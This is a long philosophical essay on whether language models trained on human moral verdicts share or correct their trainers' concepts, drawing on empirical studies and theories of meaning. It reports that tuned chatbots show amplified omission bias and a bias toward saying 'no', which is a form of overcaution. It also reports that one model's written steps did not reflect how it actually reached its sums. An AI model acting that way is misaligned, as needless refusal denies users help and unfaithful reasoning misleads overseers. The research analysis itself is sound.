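Companies usually train a chatbot on a large body of text and then on a different sort of verdict, people's ratings of its answers. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compares four chatbots of the time with people. In the first of its four studies, the chatbots and 285 Americans answered 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide, and nine problems that set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*).

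People tend to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm that results from doing nothing. Psychologists call this omission bias, and it was stronger in the chatbots than in people. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that, on questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The chatbots also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 percent of the time on average when it required no action.

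The chatbots were also biased toward answering "no". In a study based on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, Cheung and colleagues asked people and four chatbots about both doing something and not doing it. People's answers to the two versions differed by 4.6 percentage points on average, compared with 9.8 to 33.7 for the chatbots. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar bias toward "no", whether the word signaled agreement or disagreement, so this bias may have little to do with morality.

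This kind of test can reveal a mistake without an answer key. If someone answers "no" to a question and "no" to its exact opposite, at least one of the answers is wrong. But the test doesn't show which one, and it misses errors that persist however the question is worded. The townspeople would pass it, because they judge that overcharging a traveler isn't unfair no matter how they are asked.

The last study compared three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 to find the source of the biases. The version trained only to predict text didn't show strong biases of either kind, and neither did Centaur, a version further trained on data from psychology experiments. The version tuned for use as a chatbot showed both, so the biases probably didn't come from the original text or from further training in general. Maier blames efforts to match what the company and its users thought was good behavior for a chatbot.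 A rater might, for instance, reasonably approve of a single cautious "no" because she doesn't see that the model also answers "no" to the opposite question. But the comparison covers only one family of models and doesn't identify which part of the tuning was responsible.

It is less clear that omission bias is always a mistake. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the earlier work for using only 13 dilemmas of this kind and offers 218, each in two versions. In one dilemma, a driver has badly injured a deer. In the first version, a friend will kill it humanely if the driver asks. In the second, the friend will kill it unless the driver objects. A model that answers "no" both times lets the deer suffer in the first version and die quickly in the second, and Lee and colleagues count this as omission bias. Yet some moral philosophers think that bringing about a death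 is harder to justify than allowing one. Someone who agrees could consistently answer "no" both times. Lee and colleagues say that their measure doesn't imply that either acting or not acting is morally better.

Across the eight models tested, the share of double "no" answers ranged from 6 percent to 55 percent. In each of the three model families with two sizes, the larger model gave fewer. The smaller Llama 3.1 gave them 49 percent of the time and the larger one 11 percent. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate but most often made the opposite choice, favoring action in both versions in 23 percent of its answers. Asking models to state a general moral principle before answering reduced double "no" answers on average, while asking for a tentative answer first increased them.

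### Learners that outdo their sources

Training can also remove errors, most clearly in chess. In *Transcendence*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict moves in online games between players rated no higher than 1000, who are near beginners. When the model always played the move it considered most probable, its rating was about 1500. Beginners blunder in different ways, so choosing the most likely move removes their independent errors, as a majority vote would. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them, which Zhang and colleagues attributed to less variety in the data.

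*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu et al., 2025) describes two more ways a model can outdo its sources. The model can follow whichever source is best on the kind of question at hand, or combine what several sources know to answer a question that none of them could. The first would help in the version of the town where 30 percent of the judges are right about travelers, but only if something in the data showed that those judges were more reliable on that subject.

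Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, removed a different kind of error. They had a small model, about as capable as GPT-2, label cases in a range of language tasks, and then trained GPT-4 on the flawed labels. GPT-4 did better than the small model, and it came close to the level of GPT-3.5 when the training also rewarded confidence in its own answers. Only one model supplied the labels, so its mistakes couldn't be outvoted, and many of them were presumably systematic. GPT-4 could avoid these mistakes because it had already learned a good deal about the tasks from other text and didn't easily learn to imitate them. Burns and colleagues warned that future models might find human errors easier to imitate.

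That result is more encouraging for the town than the chess result, since it suggests that a model can avoid reproducing a consistent error in its labels. But a few of the tasks came from ETHICS, where the "correct" answers were crowdworkers' verdicts. Where GPT-4 did better than its teacher on these tasks, it agreed more with the crowdworkers, and any errors they shared counted as correct. Similarly, a model trained on a wide range of text before it saw the town's labels might judge travelers more generously than the townspeople do, but only because people elsewhere do. This would be an improvement if those people are right and mean the same thing by "unfair".

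Later work on weak teachers is also limited by measuring success against labels that the researchers treated as correct. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that a strong model gains more from a weak teacher when the two know different things. It also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve, so a model checking another would be more likely to share its errors. In 2026 Anthropic reported that, in one experiment, Claude agents searching for better training methods closed nearly all of the performance gap between training on a weak teacher's labels and training on the labels treated as correct.

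### Departures from the human average

If more capable models avoid more of their sources' errors, we might expect them to agree less with ordinary people where ordinary people are wrong. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) found that more capable models do agree less with ordinary people. He asked 21 models from six companies to read 116 short descriptions of bad or odd behavior and rate how wrong each behavior was, from 0 to 4. A nationally representative sample of Americans had rated the same descriptions for a 2015 study. The descriptions were based on moral foundations theory, which holds that people's moral intuitions rest on a few basic values, such as care, fairness, loyalty and authority.

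The models ranked the descriptions in roughly the same order as people did, but on average they were harsher about cruelty, unfairness and restrictions on liberty, and more lenient about disloyalty, disobedience and degrading behavior. A typical loyalty item describes an employee who jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. At almost every AI company, the larger and more capable models were further from the human average. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025), which compared fifteen models with people on utilitarian dilemmas without assuming a correct answer, also found that models often departed from human judgments.

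Kirgis calls the trend "(possibly) concerning", but his data fit several explanations. Americans may exaggerate how wrong it is to make jokes at one's employer's expense, and better models may have corrected the error. Or Americans may be right about loyalty, and the models may have drifted away from a value that their makers neglected. The distance between the models' ratings and the average would be the same in both cases. The direction of the change doesn't settle the question either. According to the theory, liberals give less weight than conservatives to loyalty and authority, so the two groups might disagree about whether the trend is progress or a loss.

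The models might also have come to match a different group of people. The companies choose who rates their models' answers, and if those raters are more liberal than the average American, the models could be matching them as closely as Delphi matched its crowdworkers. Kirgis thinks the differences between companies fit this kind of explanation, but says he can't establish where in training they arose. He also compared the models with only one human sample. The models' answers may also depend on details of the questions. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' responses in moral tasks were highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)".

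The models and the Americans may also not have been rating the same thing. The survey includes harmless breaches of custom, such as using an old rotary phone and refusing to buy a new one. Most of the models rated these at about zero, lower than people did. Perhaps the people were mistaken to see anything wrong with the phone. Or perhaps they used "wrong" loosely, for anything odd or annoying, while the models' ratings reflect a narrower, strictly moral sense. The same difference in meaning could affect the ratings of some disloyal and disobedient acts. Part of the measured distance would then be neither correction nor drift, and more ratings of the same kind wouldn't show how large that part is.

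## Whether a model can have the moral concept its trainers have

People can misuse a word and still mean by it what everyone else means. In 1979 Tyler Burge described a man who has had arthritis in his joints for years and now tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor says it can't have, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man accepts this and asks what is wrong with his thigh. It is natural to say that he had a false belief about arthritis. If his dispositions alone fixed what he meant, he would have had a true belief about a broader ailment that can also affect thighs, and the doctor would have had nothing to correct.

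Burge holds that the man's word applies to whatever the doctor's word applies to, because he belongs to a community that uses the word and he defers to people who know more. A model trained on verdicts might be in a similar position. If it got the word "unfair" from people who mean unfair by it, it might be misapplying that concept when it outputs "not unfair" about the overcharged traveler. Its wrong dispositions would then not show that it had acquired a different concept.

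### Inheriting what a word refers to

Kripke gave the best-known account of how a word's reference passes from one person to another. Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, adapts one of his examples. Martha, who has lived for years on a remote island, first hears of Barack Obama when a conspiracy theorist tells her that he wasn't born in the United States. Her only belief about Obama is false, but if she asks whether he is still alive, she is asking about him, because her use of the name belongs to a chain of conversations that leads back to him.

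Kripke added the condition that a hearer must intend to keep the reference a name already had. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark isn't talking about the emperor. Koch assumes that language models have no intentions, but he thinks the condition is there to secure continuity with earlier use. People need this intention because they are free to use a word in a new way, whereas engineers build a model to go on using words as its training texts do. Mitchell Green objected that models process language very differently from people, and can't see a beach ball in order to call it red. In *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, Koch replies that Kripke's theory never required speakers to recognize the things they name.

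Others reach a similar conclusion with shorter arguments. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen think it is enough to pick up a word by interacting with a community that uses it, and that a model does this by training on the community's texts. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever propose an account that doesn't involve mental states, in which a system can denote the main causal source of the information it received in training.

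Koch extends his argument from names to words such as "gold" and "money", which apply to whatever is of the same type as certain samples. He doesn't discuss moral words, and Moral Twin Earth is an argument that causal theories fail for them. But that argument concerns how "wrong" gets its reference in the first place. Koch treats this as a separate matter from how a word's reference is passed on, so a model could inherit the reference of "wrong" whatever gave the word that reference among people. (If moral words only express attitudes, there is no reference to inherit.)

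Inheritance doesn't help decide what the townspeople mean. If their "unfair" means unfair-to-insiders, a model that learned the word only from them would inherit that meaning. Cappelen and Dever's principle doesn't settle what they mean either, at least where the town is uniform. Every act that led the townspeople to say "unfair" was both unfair and unfair to an insider, so either property could be the source of their information. Most models have also learned from much text written elsewhere, and it isn't obvious which community they belong to when they give a verdict about the town.

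### Whether the outputs mean anything

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject all of these accounts. Their argument has two premises:

1. Words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions.
2. Language models can't plausibly have such intentions.
3. So their outputs have no meaning.

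If they are right, a model that outputs "not unfair" about the traveler has not made a mistake, because it hasn't said anything.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with an example of an ambiguous word. Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes that is what she means. They think that what she said is still false, because she meant the animal.

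The example is convincing, but it concerns a word with two conventional meanings, so something has to determine which one the speaker means. A word with only one meaning might not require an intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that any set of sounds or marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages, so a speaker has to latch on to the conventions of one. Koch could agree that something must connect a speaker with existing conventions, and say that training does this. Kripke's wording favors Hattiangadi and Schoubye, since he wrote that the hearer must intend to keep the reference. But Koch seems right about the purpose of the condition, and a system that can't decide to use an existing name for something new may not need to meet it.

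For the second premise, they point out that models work with tokens, chunks of text that engineers choose for efficiency and that often don't match meaningful units. They add that a model represents "bat" by the same vector, or list of numbers, whichever kind of bat the text is about. The same type of network can also learn from protein structures or brain scans, and it has no information that its numbers stand for words. Its training rewards predicting tokens, so if it intends anything, it intends to predict the next token.

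The claim about "bat" is true only of the vector a model starts with. Budding (2025) explains in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that the network then takes the surrounding words into account, so its later representations of the two kinds of bat can differ. This matters because Hattiangadi and Schoubye don't require a conscious intention. On their account, Sita implicitly intends to talk about the animal if a thought containing her concept of the animal leads her to speak. Whether a model has internal states that play this role is partly an empirical question.

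Budding uses Martin Davies's definition of tacit knowledge to argue that some models do have states of roughly this kind. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also draw on Davies's work. In one experiment, researchers altered a model's stored association between the Eiffel Tower and Paris so that it placed the tower in Berlin. The model then also produced text about passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way there, so a single internal state seems to have been responsible for many different outputs. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say that this state concerns only the words "Eiffel Tower" and "Berlin". They imagine a community whose language has the grammar of English but wildly different meanings, and argue that a model trained on its texts would end up with the same weights. This is a good reason to deny that the weights alone determine what the outputs mean, but Putnam's Twin Earth suggests that people's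 brains alone don't determine what they mean either.

Hattiangadi also denies that meaning is normative, which is compatible with her view that a model's output is meaningless. She and Schoubye appeal only to intentions and beliefs, which are psychological facts about speakers. These facts can help determine what a word correctly applies to without obliging anyone to use it correctly. So they don't need to argue that a machine's words are meaningless because a machine can't have obligations, an argument that assumes the normativism she rejects. In their view, a model's output resembles the trail of an ant that happens to spell out a sentence in the sand. The ant hasn't said anything, even though it has broken no rule of English.

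Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people learn from chatbots. Readers treat the output as though a competent speaker had written it, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the meaning readers give it "ersatz meaning". They recommend choosing the interpretation likely to teach the reader most. For the output "not unfair", this advice might favor the narrow reading, on which it means, correctly, that the shopkeeper wasn't unfair to an insider. But someone using the model to detect unfair treatment of travelers has to read "unfair" as covering travelers too, and on that reading the output is false. It hardly matters to that person whether the model itself said something false or the output is false only under the pretense that a competent speaker wrote it.

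### What would count as evidence of a concept

Even if a network sorts pictures of cats and dogs perfectly, we may not know which rule it uses. In Budding's example, its answers might fit both "pointy ears mean cat" and "slit pupils mean cat". Testing it on pictures of animals with floppy ears and slit pupils would show which of the two rules its answers fit. But Budding thinks that matching behavior shows only that a system conforms to a rule. To have tacit knowledge of the rule, the system must contain a structure that the rule describes and that produces the behavior. One image classifier labeled horses correctly by relying on a watermark that appeared on all the horse photographs it had learned from.

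Suppose researchers looked inside a model trained on the town's verdicts and found a component that responded to where the victim came from. Suppose also that when they switched it off, the model output "unfair" for travelers as well as neighbors. They would then know how the model had been producing its verdicts, but not whether the component interfered with the concept *unfair* or was part of the concept *unfair-to-insiders*.

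Burge's patient provides a different kind of evidence when he accepts the doctor's correction. Researchers could likewise show a model the traveler's complaint and see whether its verdict changes. They would also have to test bad corrections, such as a user's insistence on an obviously false definition of arthritis, because a model that accepts those just as readily isn't deferring to anyone's knowledge.

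### Kripke's argument and the testing of models

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply Kripke's argument to how researchers test models. New test cases, even unusual ones, only add to a finite record of use, so they don't establish that a model has acquired the rule for further cases. Barman and colleagues propose testing two abilities that they think let a learner go beyond its examples: abstraction, which replaces particular values with variables, and recursion, which applies a procedure repeatedly to its own results.

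One test of abstraction gave ten models 214 pairs of school word problems. In the first problem of one pair, Janet gets 16 eggs a day, eats three, bakes with four, and sells the rest for $2 each. Each model had to write a general formula, here (a − b − c) × d, and then apply its own formula to the second problem, in which a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks, sets aside 89 and 53, and sells the rest for $17 each.

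Two of the models, Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-8B, scored 91.6 and 90.2 percent when they solved the second problems directly, but 86.9 and 72.0 percent when they used their own formulas. When the largest number in each problem had 13 digits, the formula scores fell to 43.5 and 30.4 percent. Many of the failures came after a model had found the correct formula. In the 191 cases where Qwen3-32B had found it, the model solved 181 problems with ordinary numbers but only 90 with very large ones.

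The ten models also answered 500 yes-or-no geometry questions, each of which came with the rule for answering it. Llama-3.1-70B got 80 percent right, and 69 percent right with sound reasoning. OLMo-2-32B got 57.4 percent right, not much better than guessing, and only 17.6 percent right with sound reasoning.

To test recursion, the researchers gave several models a rule for adding one column at a time and asked them to write out every step. When the numbers went from five digits to 35, Qwen3-32B's score fell from 90 to 39 percent, and Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 82 percent to zero.

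### A different rule or a limit of performance

These models' mistakes on long numbers don't show that they compute some function other than addition, one that agrees with it mainly for short numbers. Ruth also makes mistakes on long sums, and nobody infers that she means something else by "+". Drawing that conclusion about the models repeats the error of simple dispositionalism.

Barman and colleagues allow for limits of memory and precision, but they expect a system that has the rule to get worse gradually. In a separate experiment, the model Lucie-7B, trained on sums with numbers of up to 30 digits, scored 98.6 percent within that range but 2.3 percent on numbers only three or four digits longer. Ordinary fatigue or forgetfulness wouldn't produce such a steep drop.

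Yet the errors might still have a cause other than the wrong rule. A small model, Qwen3-0.6B, got none of its longer sums right until the researchers gave it information about which column each digit belonged to. It then got 34.2 percent right, although this information didn't include how to carry. Barman and colleagues take the improvement to support their view that a learner needs something beyond the examples to guide how it extends them. The improvement also suggests that part of the model's trouble was keeping digits lined up. If squared paper helped a person keep her place in a long sum, we wouldn't say that the paper changed what she meant by "+".

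In its written steps, Qwen3-32B recorded the right carry only 49.4 percent of the time, about as often as if it had always written the same digit. For 55900 + 40560, its steps led to 100000, but it gave the correct answer, 96460. Only 28 of its 594 correct sums matched the result of its own steps. So it wasn't following the procedure it had been given, and was evidently finding the sums in some other way. It could still have been adding, since people who add with an abacus don't follow that procedure either.

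None of the ten models had more than about 70 billion parameters, and the researchers turned off the Qwen3 models' extended reasoning, so the scores are weak evidence about the strongest systems of 2026. Barman and colleagues chose arithmetic because everyone can agree on the correct answer to a longer sum. Nobody has a comparable procedure for working out whether a new kind of act is unfair, so it would be harder to tell when a model had extended the concept of unfairness wrongly.

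### Moral reasoning and its imitation

In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in *Nature*, Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) describe a moral version of the difficulty. They call it the facsimile problem because a model may imitate reasoning without genuine understanding. They also point out that moral decisions depend on many considerations at once and that people around the world have different moral views. They recommend tests that try to expose false competence as well as tests that could confirm real competence. The University of Alabama at Birmingham's account of the paper gives the example of a model that allocates organ transplants, where people would need to know how it reached its decisions.

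The survey *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that if moral competence requires motivation and concern for others, current models lack it altogether. Having a moral concept probably requires less, since a shopkeeper who doesn't care about travelers may still know that he is treating them unfairly.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, compare predicting people's verdicts with predicting their answers to mathematical questions. A perfect predictor of those answers would repeat common errors, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller, so perfect prediction wouldn't make it good at mathematics. They therefore asked six models not only to reach a conclusion about each case but also to identify its morally relevant features, weigh them, explain why they mattered and say what further information would help. About 590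 people compared the answers in pairs. On 12 cases taken from earlier research, every model did at least as well as lay people on every task.

The researchers then prepared 12 new cases, with the relevant features buried among irrelevant details and without morally loaded words. Three of the six models now did worse than lay people at identifying what mattered, and the other three did about the same. This suggests that the earlier cases had made the relevant features easier for the models to identify. But the models might also have seen the published cases in training, and the raters may have rewarded style as well as insight. Professional philosophers did no better than lay people on the new cases.

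More recent work has superseded the result about buried details. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar says that the study he co-wrote with Kilov used too few cases. He and his colleagues have since tested models on 1,000 cases, and found that irrelevant details, distractions and surrounding chat didn't stop the models from picking out the relevant features. Based on these results and on comparisons with expert-written scoring guides, he thinks that moral reasoning about short written cases is "either solved or solvable".

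The larger test measured whether a model picked out much the same features with and without the distractions. A very small model failed, so the test isn't trivial. But the townspeople, or a model that overlooked travelers' interests in both versions, would do well on it.

Lazar considers coherence across many judgments a harder test. His team wrote 100 series of seven statements, in which each statement describes something more worth choosing than the one before, and had models choose between these and unrelated statements. A model with coherent values should choose the better versions more often. The best models scored between 70 and 80 percent, while a model without the later stages of training scored 10 percent. A high score would be some evidence that a model's answers come from a stable set of values, but not that those values are good.

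### Sharing a concept and getting it right

If Koch is right, if his argument extends to moral words, and if the townspeople mean unfair by "unfair", then a model trained on their verdicts could inherit the concept, and its verdict about the overcharged traveler would be false. But inheriting the concept wouldn't make the model's next verdict more likely to be correct. Theories of inherited reference make reference easy to acquire so that ignorant and misinformed people can have it. Martha can refer to Obama although everything she believes about him is false, and a model could likewise use the concept unfair and be wrong about every traveler.

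Burge's patient ends up with a true belief because he talks to a doctor who knows more about arthritis than he does. If a model deferred to the townspeople, they would only repeat that overcharging travelers is fine. It would do better to defer to the travelers, or to the few locals who object, but someone would first have to establish that these people know more about unfairness than the locals who approve of overcharging.

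## Defining competence without presupposing the concept

To find out who knows more about unfairness, we need an account of what makes someone a competent judge of it. Anna's mistake about the jacket suggests one. Under a yellow lamp she called a blue jacket "green", but in daylight she would have called it "blue". Perhaps a word applies to whatever its speaker would apply it to in good conditions, and a judge is competent about a case if she considers it in such conditions.

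Most attempts to repair simple dispositionalism take this form. For Anna's word, the definition would be:

"Green" applies to a thing if and only if Anna, in conditions C, would call it "green".

According to Boghossian's 1989 survey, Fred Dretske took C to be the conditions in which the speaker first learned the word, while others took it to be those in which her mind is working as it evolved to work. Boghossian argues that C must make mistakes impossible, because otherwise the definition will put wrongly labeled things in the word's extension. He adds that a dispositionalist must describe C without mentioning meanings or the contents of beliefs and intentions, since these are what she wants to explain.

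### The charge of circularity

Kripke doubted that anyone could meet both requirements at once. Suppose a man called Oscar never carries. He adds each column separately, so he answers 28 to 19 + 19 and 115 to 68 + 57. The charge of circularity runs like this:

1. If conditions C are to show what Oscar means by "+", they must exclude every condition in which he would make a mistake.
2. An answer is a mistake only relative to what he means. If he means addition, 28 is a mistake. If he means the function that leaves out carrying, 28 is correct.
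3. So nobody can tell which conditions to exclude without already knowing what he means.
4. But the point of specifying C was to find out what he means.

Lane, in *Semantic Dispositionalism and the Rule-Following Paradox*, presents this as a dilemma. Gertrude usually answers addition problems with the sum, but sometimes she gives a number one too high, rolls her eyes because she dislikes arithmetic, or sneezes on hearing "57". A theory that counts all these reactions gets her meaning wrong. If we exclude the unwanted ones by adding "other things being equal", we have to explain what that phrase covers, and the only thing those reactions obviously have in common is that none of them is the sum.

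Some circular explanations are harmless. "One person buys a thing if and only if another sells it to her" won't help someone who has no idea of trade, but it states a real connection. Lane allows that something similar may hold of the claim that if Gertrude means goat by "goat", she will use the word to speak of goats, all else being equal. This claim is a platitude, and probably true. Non-reductionists, who think that nobody can explain meaning in more basic terms, look for less obvious connections. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Verheggen argues that no one could have a language without having interacted with another person and with things in a world they share. Such a connection would be worth knowing even though it doesn't reduce meaning to anything else.

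Circularity is vicious in a theory that aims at such a reduction. It is also vicious, for a more practical reason, if we need the account to find out what a word applies to. Only the practical problem arises for someone who wants to describe a competent judge of unfairness. She can mention what the judge believes and what other words mean, as long as she doesn't rely on a view about which acts are unfair. A definition could therefore fail as a theory of meaning and still help her choose judges.

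### Misleading beliefs

Boghossian thought that Kripke had dismissed ideal conditions too quickly, and he gave his own argument. In his example, Neil sees a currawong, an Australian bird that looks something like a magpie, and judges it to be a magpie.

1. A dispositional theory needs conditions in which Neil would judge that something is a magpie only if it is one.
2. What he judges depends on his other beliefs. He might take the currawong for a magpie because he thinks magpies look like that, because he thinks there are no other birds nearby, or because he trusts the Pope about everything and the Pope has called this bird a magpie.
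3. There is no end to the sets of beliefs that could mislead him. Given suitable ones, almost any sight could lead him to almost any judgment.
4. So C must guarantee that he has none of them.
5. To guarantee this without mentioning the contents of beliefs, the theorist would have to explain in non-semantic terms what it is to have a belief with a given content.
6. Anyone who could do that would already have a reductive theory of content, and wouldn't need a dispositional one.

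Excluding background beliefs altogether doesn't help, because Neil needs some idea of what magpies look like to recognize one. A dispositionalist might object that condition C could still exist even if, as the argument shows, nobody can write it down. This is a fair point about what determines meaning, but we can't use a condition that nobody can state to identify competent judges.

Boghossian has another worry, even if we may describe C in any terms we like. Whether a thing is round doesn't depend on what anyone would judge, so it is hard to see why any conditions should guarantee that people get it right. Perhaps pain is different, and nobody in good conditions can be wrong about whether she is in pain. But if unfairness is like roundness in not depending on anyone's judgment, as some moral realists believe, even the most competent judge could be wrong about it.

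The argument about Neil's beliefs is less damaging to someone who only wants to choose judges, since she can mention beliefs. A man in the town may think it fine to overcharge travelers because he believes they are all rich, or that they expect to haggle. We can check whether these beliefs are true without deciding what is unfair, and require a competent judge not to hold them if they are false. But he may also believe that outsiders have no claim to the marked price. This belief may mislead him, as Neil's idea of a magpie misleads Neil, or it may be part of knowing how the town's word works. We can't count it as misleading without first deciding which.

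### Warren's normal situations

Warren's version of dispositionalism counts only a person's stable answers in normal situations, and doesn't try to list misleading beliefs. A situation is normal if nothing is interfering with her general cognitive functioning, as drunkenness, exhaustion or mind-altering chemicals in the air would. Warren has to explain what counts as interference without mentioning mistakes. Berg (2025), in *Problems for 'standard' dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*, reports that Warren appeals to the situations in which human cognition evolved and developed. Oxygen affects what people say at least as much as alcohol does, but it doesn't count as interference because human beings evolved in it.

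Warren's account deals well with someone who forgets to carry at the seventeenth step of a long sum. In normal situations he nearly always carries at that step, so the slip doesn't affect what he means. Oscar, however, leaves out the carrying even when he is sober, rested and breathing good air, so on Warren's account he means the function that his answers fit, and his answer of 28 is correct. That may be true of Oscar, but the account gives the same result if he had a bad teacher and is trying to work out totals like everyone else.

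Miller objects, in the Stanford Encyclopedia entry he wrote with Sultanescu, that Warren's conditions leave two possibilities open. A woman who reliably gives sums might mean addition and be answering correctly, or she might mean one of infinitely many functions like quaddition and be answering incorrectly. Miller can't see how a non-semantic description of normal situations could exclude all these functions unless it included the condition that she means addition.

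Warren could reply that the second possibility isn't real, because having the disposition is what meaning addition consists in. This is persuasive in Ruth's case. It is hard to believe that she is clear-headed, always gives the sum, and is always wrong when the numbers are large. But Oscar could plausibly mean addition and still go wrong whenever he should have carried, as plenty of children probably have for a week or two. Miller's objection is therefore stronger in cases like Oscar's than in Miller's own example.

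Warren admits that people can make errors even in normal situations, since "some rogue interfering factors may have slipped through the net". Berg asks why these count as errors if a person's dispositions in those situations determine what is correct. Warren can explain an isolated slip as a departure from what the person nearly always does, but he has no explanation for an error that she nearly always makes. Berg's example is a speaker who can't tell elms from beeches and calls both "elms", while accepting that they are different trees and that "elm" is the name of only one. Warren's account implies that this speaker means elm or beech, and so has been right to call beeches "elms". But then it would be strange for her to accept correction from a botanist who pointed out the difference, since she would have made no mistake.

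Berg also describes a function that the requirement of stable answers doesn't rule out. If a woman's attempts at 68 + 57 are numbered, "+" could stand for quaddition on attempts with a prime number and for addition on all the others. If she always answers 125, she is then wrong on every prime-numbered attempt. But primes make up 25 of the first 100 numbers and less than 8 percent of the first million, and their share approaches zero. In the long run, her answers therefore fit this function almost perfectly, which is all Warren requires. He could add that she means whichever function fits best, which would be addition. That seems a reasonable repair, but it doesn't help with Oscar, whose answers fit the wrong function best.

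### The whole of a speaker's use

Jackman, in *Answering Kripke's Skeptic*, agrees that no select group of dispositions fixes what a word means, but thinks Kripke should have considered all of them together. On holistic theories like those of W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson, we start with every sentence a person holds true and look for the interpretation that best fits the whole collection, giving more weight to her central beliefs than to peripheral ones. Everything she is disposed to say counts toward the interpretation, though any of it could be wrong.

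A mistake is then a disposition that conflicts with more firmly entrenched ones. Jackman is disposed to call a distant, badly lit raccoon a "cat". This is an error because he would call it a "raccoon" from closer up, and because he believes that cats don't turn into raccoons when someone approaches them.

On this view, Oscar's sums are only part of the evidence about what he means by "+". By his method, 19 + 1 is 10. But if he has nineteen coins and someone gives him another, he will count twenty, and he presumably thinks that "+" is for finding totals. Once he notices the conflict, he has to give something up. If he gives up the answer 10, he meant addition all along and his method was faulty. If he is content to say that "+" has nothing to do with totals, he probably meant something else. A sensible teacher would conclude the same, and Jackman's account supports these conclusions without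 assuming that Oscar means addition.

The account assumes that we can tell which sentences a person holds true. Jackman says that holistic theorists differ over how far they want to reduce meaning to something else. Quine began with behavior, whereas Davidson began with an attitude that arguably involves meaning already, so a strict reductionist may be dissatisfied. Still, Boghossian's argument about Neil doesn't apply in the same way, because a holist can keep the misleading beliefs in the collection and let other beliefs outweigh them.

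The difficulty is in deciding how to weigh a person's conflicting beliefs. Jackman has suggested elsewhere that her words have whatever meanings would make true the sentences she would still accept if she knew of all the conflicts among her beliefs and revised them through an idealized process. We can describe someone as knowing about a conflict between her beliefs without deciding which belief is correct. But a person can also remove a conflict by losing interest in it or by suffering a blow to the head, so we need a way to tell revision from damage. In Oscar's case, nobody would disagree about which changes count as revision and which as damage.

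### Settling disagreements

Philip Pettit's account begins with what people do when their answers differ. If Anna calls the jacket "green" in the evening and "blue" the next morning, or if she and a friend disagree about it, they assume that something went wrong at least once and look for the cause. People discount what they see under yellow lamps because doing so makes their answers agree again. Pettit connects this assumption with teaching and learning in *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-following*, where he says that creatures who learn from one another can recognize that if they classify things differently, "at least one of us is not operating properly".

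*Rules, Meaning and Intention* (Boghossian 2005) quotes the definition of bad conditions that Pettit drew from this practice. Roughly, a factor is unfavorable if people would agree most in the long run by treating it as a source of error. The definition works well for Oscar, provided he takes part in the practice. His answers differ from his neighbors' and from his own counts, and treating the missing step as the source of error removes both discrepancies.

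Boghossian suspects that Pettit's view is circular, although he says he isn't fully confident that he has understood it. Pettit identifies favorable conditions with those that people would be right to treat as favorable, but which conditions those are depends on what the people mean. For example, the shape of a large object is easiest to judge from some distance and its texture from close up, so we can't tell whether standing far away is a handicap until we know whether the word stands for a shape or a texture.

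Pettit could answer that people who use a word for a texture will agree more often if they step closer, and that an observer could notice this without knowing what the word means. But agreement alone isn't enough, because people would agree perfectly about "red" if they decided to call everything red. Pettit's definition rules this out by requiring that they agree in using the word for the property it currently ascribes, but we can't apply that requirement without knowing which property this is. Guardo (2012) makes a more general objection in *Kripke's Account of the Rule-Following Considerations*. Even if everyone agrees about the word "carmine" in certain conditions, something must already settle that their agreement shows what carmine things look like, rather than what other things look like.

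Pettit assumes that people have beliefs, desires and intentions, and asks how they manage to follow rules. He is not trying to reduce all content to something else. The search for causes of disagreement is useful for explaining how people follow rules, and for choosing judges, even if the definition is circular. It has uncovered many sources of error, including bad light and color blindness, but it can't begin until somebody disagrees.

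### Wright's two demands

Crispin Wright asks whether good judges are right because they detect an independent fact, or whether the fact consists in what good judges would say. It is plausible that a hat is fashionable because the right people, in the right circumstances, would judge that it is. It isn't plausible that a table is round for that kind of reason. Wright calls facts of the hat's kind judgment-dependent. Colors are a disputed case, and he uses them to show what a definition would have to look like:

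If conditions C hold, then a person would judge that a thing is blue if and only if it is blue.

Boghossian's 1989 paper explains two demands that Wright places on the conditions C. First, they must be substantial. If C were "whatever it takes for the person to be right about color", the statement would be true, but a similar statement would be true of roundness and every other property. Second, whether C holds must not depend on which things are blue. "In daylight, with time to look carefully" seems to meet both demands.

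Wright proposes that meaning and intention are judgment-dependent too, so what Oscar means by "+" depends on his own best judgment about what he means. If he says he uses it for totals, and there is no special reason to doubt him, then he means addition and 28 is wrong. This deals with Oscar's case quickly and plausibly. Wright treats judgment as basic, so he isn't offering a reduction.

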